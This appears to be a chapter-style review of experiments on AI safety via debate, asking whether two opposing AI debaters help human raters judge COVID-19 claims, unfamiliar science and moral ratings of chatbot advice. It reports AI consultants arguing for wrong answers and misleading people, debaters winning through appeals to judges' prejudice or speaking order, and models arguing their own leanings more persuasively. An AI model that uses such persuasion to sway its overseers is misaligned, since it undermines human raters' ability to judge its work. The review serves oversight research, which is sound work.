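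"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a small experiment without people. A program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the program chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. In a debate about the affair answer, direct quotes from the conversation could play a similar role.

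A moral debate may never come down to a step that anyone can check, because the two sides could agree on every fact of a case and still weigh privacy differently. Irving and colleagues also point out that a debate follows one line of argument, but many judgements depend on combining several. They accept that someone could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

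Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier of the judge's existing tendencies. Debate improves the judgment of someone who is biased but willing to reconsider, but it worsens the judgment of someone who happily accepts anything that confirms a prejudice, because debaters then win by appealing to that prejudice.

### Debates about COVID-19

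In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Participants gave an answer and a confidence score, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. They could ask the AI questions during the rounds. GPT-4o played every AI role and had sources to cite.

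The analysis covers 448 sessions in each format. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The consultancy average combines large effects in opposite directions:

| First answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
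| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

When people started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept their answer only 49.3% of the time. As in the earlier experiments, recording an answer first gave limited protection against being misled. But people didn't follow the consultant blindly, since they switched to its answer about 75% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong.

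Based on the published figures, debate had an advantage over consultancy because people were less likely to abandon a right first answer. They did so in about 15% of cases with debate, compared with 31% with consultancy. They corrected a wrong first answer about equally often in both formats (45% with debate and 46% with consultancy).

Whether a company should prefer debate for factual questions depends on how accurate its AI is. In the consultancy sessions, people ended up right 84% of the time after hearing from a consultant that was right, and 37% of the time after hearing from one that was wrong. If people kept responding the same way, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them more accurate than the debates did. Rahman and colleagues designed their consultants to be right only about half the time. Debate can still be useful for moral ratings, where a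 critic's accuracy is unknown and a company has reason to care about the answers people abandon.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points both for people with mainstream views about the pandemic and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 56.0%, so they could evidently still be misled by a bad argument about a specific claim. It raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%, so debate's advantage over consultancy in that group was small and could be due to chance.

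People were overconfident in both formats. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate. After consultancy it was 0.335, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

The experiment had no group that just thought again or read the sources alone, so we can't tell how much of the 7-point gain required a debate. The averages also suggest that only about 51 of the 68 participants judged debates. But initial accuracy was similar in the two formats, so differences between their participants are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

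### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" and the history of supersonic airliners. They ran five experiments and gave each person only one item, so that reading one debate couldn't affect how someone judged another. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim, each writing three statements of up to 100 words, and people read the finished debate.

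In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultant group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The groups were small, with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultant group, judging from the percentages. The debate group's gain therefore amounts to 15 more people with the right answer.

The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to normal after an unlucky start. On final answers alone, the debate group was about 9 percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the standard error was nearly 8, so this difference isn't convincing by itself. Another group read debates before discussing them with other people, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. That gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple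 tests, but it is in the same direction and doesn't depend on a low start.

Researchers tested some participants on a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% on the claim they had judged before the debate. They may have learned something they could use elsewhere, but their accuracy on the related claim wasn't significantly better than guessing.

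Carro and colleagues also combined people's answers into group verdicts. The accuracy of simple majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These figures are based on answers from the other experiments, so they aren't independent evidence that debate works. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

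Some of the benefit of voting is arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever tendency the individuals already have, and debate helped here by raising people's accuracy from slightly below 50% to above it.

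A vote on moral ratings shows what most raters think, which may be wrong, and discards the minority's view. Giving confident raters extra votes is even harder to justify. Confidence somewhat predicted accuracy in these experiments, but a rater who is certain that privacy outweighs honesty doesn't deserve more say than one who finds the case difficult.

### Why another two-sided display didn't help

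The Google DeepMind fact-checking study found no gain from showing raters the AI's best case for each answer, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant gain in overall accuracy from a pair of opposing arguments. Several differences between the studies could explain why debate did better in the two experiments above.

The most obvious difference is that the two sides in the fact-checking display didn't reply to each other, so it was really two consultancies side by side. Rahman and colleagues' participants could also question both sides, but this can't be essential, since Carro and colleagues' participants improved after only reading debates, which did include replies.

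Debates may help less if they are too short or too long. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers in earlier reading-comprehension experiments. Too much text may put raters off, as it may have in the fact-checking study. Carro and colleagues kept a whole debate to about 600 words. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, far longer than most raters would spend on a single item.

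The judges and items differed as well. The fact-checkers were doing their usual work, on sentences chosen because the AI was uncertain about them. If the AI lacks the answer, neither side has much to expose. Carro and colleagues chose topics that most participants knew little about and debaters that probably had a lot of information on them. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This seems the most plausible explanation, and it is discouraging for moral rating. An AI may have more information than a rater about medicine or the law, but the rater can read everything the user wrote about the affair, and it isn't clear that the AI is a better judge of how much privacy matters.

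Finally, Rahman's and Carro's teams compared people's answers before and after a debate, while the fact-checking study compared raters who saw the two-sided display with raters who had no help. Seeing a good case on each side may also have led more fact-checkers to say they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, an answer that counted as wrong. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so how much each one matters is a guess.

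### AI debaters on subjective questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Four AI models debated one another, and a fifth, weaker model judged. The questions had no answer key, so the study measured which debater won rather than accuracy.

The judge usually favoured the same answer to a question no matter which models were debating it. On average, it made the same choice in about 85% of the debates on a question and 78% of the consultancies, in which a model argues for only one side. Carro and colleagues think the judge's existing views strongly influenced its choices, but one answer may also have had better arguments behind it. Either way, the debates moved this judge less than the consultancies did, which fits the finding that people are better at keeping right answers in a debate.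 On a moral question, nobody can tell whether keeping an answer shows good judgement or stubbornness.

When the AI debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance in five of the six model pairings. A company could avoid some of this bias, which is unrelated to the merits of either side, by having both models present their arguments at the same time.

The models were also more persuasive when they argued for an answer they had favoured beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The same effect could bias moral ratings. If both debaters are copies of a model that leans towards discretion, the side defending the chatbot's advice would tend to argue more persuasively, and raters' scores would drift towards the model's opinion even though the screen looks balanced. Using two different models might not help if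 they lean the same way, and if one is the better debater, its side gains an unfair advantage. One model in the study won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to people. In the 2026 experiments, debate raised one AI judge's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while another's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been due to chance. If AI judges differ this much on questions with known answers, a single AI judge is a poor substitute for human raters on questions without known answers.

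### A contrarian teammate

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) did involve people, but they discussed a dilemma with one AI instead of judging two. The researchers asked 217 university students, recruited online, whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, swerve to save ten pedestrians, or choose at random. Students answered alone, chatted by text for ten minutes in groups of three, and answered again. Some groups had three students, while in others an AI posing as a student took one of the places. The AI was either supportive or contrarian. The contrarian AI questioned assumptions and raised alternatives. Most students didn't realise it was an AI.

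The researchers measured the share of each student's claims that came with a reason or a qualification. The average was 76% in all-human groups and 77% with the contrarian AI, so the contrarian made no measurable difference to the quality of reasoning. With the supportive AI it was 86%, an improvement over the all-human groups that was only just statistically significant. People may repeat their position when they feel attacked and explain their reasons when the listener is friendly, but the study didn't test that explanation.

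Overall, about a fifth of the students changed their answer. The estimated rates were 30% with the contrarian AI, 21% with the supportive AI and 17% without AI, but these estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference. Groups with either kind of AI also shifted less between moral themes during the discussion than all-human groups. Jin and colleagues consider this a sign of better focus, but it could be a drawback for a company that wants raters to notice what everyone else has missed.

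This suggests that opposition alone isn't enough to improve moral reasoning, but it isn't strong evidence against debate. The contrarian had no opponent to challenge its claims, and its role was to stimulate conversation rather than establish that one answer was right. A company that adds a second AI should have it address specific weaknesses in the first one's case, since just disagreeing may achieve very little.

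### When both sides are defensible

In the COVID-19 experiment, "truth wins" means that people end up with the correct answer in the answer key. The phrase could mean several things in a debate about the affair answer.

Showing two AI systems arguing opposite sides could help raters reject false statements. If one side claims that the chatbot told the user to lie, the other can quote what the chatbot actually wrote. As with the other designs, this benefit is the most likely to carry over from factual tasks to moral rating. The format may also help raters reject bad logic, if they can recognise it once the other side points it out.

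*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that the right answer could be the judgement a rater would hold if he had all the relevant facts, unlimited time and a chance to correct his own biases. Philosophers call a settled state of this kind reflective equilibrium. According to the article, disagreements between individuals and cultures are likely to persist even after full reflection, so a good debate could leave one rater at 7 and another at 3.

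Or it could mean that one side is morally right and a fair debate would reveal which. Some philosophers believe moral facts exist, but a company can't check whether its debates reveal them.

On the second meaning, a debate doesn't need a winner. It succeeds if each rater ends up with a view that further argument wouldn't easily overturn. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it settles down. A rater who goes 7, 4, 6, 6, 6 seems to have reached a view. One who goes 7, 3, 7, 3 is agreeing with whoever wrote last, and his final score depends on when the debate happened to stop. (Asking this often could also make people defend their earlier scores, so a company might do it only for a sample.)

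Irving and colleagues also propose letting debaters win by admitting ignorance, if they can show that it is justified. This would suit the affair answer well, since an AI could argue that nobody can judge the advice to keep quiet without knowing whether the friend would want to be told. But the judge would have to reward such arguments sparingly, because almost any moral question lacks some relevant detail.

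If one AI argues for a 7 on the 1-to-9 scale and the other for a 3, a rater who gives a 5 may have weighed both cases or may just have split the difference, anchoring on two numbers instead of one. The AIs could more safely argue that the advice was right or wrong without naming a rating. Even then, raters might drift towards the middle out of politeness to both sides, so the company should save their first ratings and check whether the spread shrinks after the debate.

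### Testing a moral debate

A company can test for some failures without deciding which side is right. For example, it could have the stronger model defend an answer for half the raters and attack it for the other half. If the affair answer averages 6.2 when the stronger model defends it and 5.0 when the stronger model attacks it, the 1.2-point difference comes from skill in arguing. Swapping the speaking order in the same way would reveal any advantage from speaking second. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong.

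Irving and colleagues suggest testing moral debates on questions where people's unaided answers are prone to a known bias. For example, half the raters could see the affair conversation with a woman as the friend, and half with a man. Suppose the two groups rate the advice to keep quiet at 6.4 and 5.6 before the debate, and at 6.0 and 5.9 after it. The debate has made raters more consistent by narrowing the gap from 0.8 points to 0.1, even though nobody knows the correct rating. This test would miss any bias that affects both versions equally.

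Full debates would be expensive. At $18 an hour, an 11-minute session costs $3.30, compared with 30 cents for a one-minute rating. A company could reserve full debates for items on which unassisted raters disagree, or show raters a finished debate of a few hundred words.

A simpler version would keep the ordinary critique and have a second AI write one reply to it. For the affair critique, the second AI might reply that the friend may already know. The rater would have less to read than in a full debate and would still see the critique challenged before relying on it. However, the reply would come last, so the company would need to let the critic respond for some raters and check whether their ratings differ.
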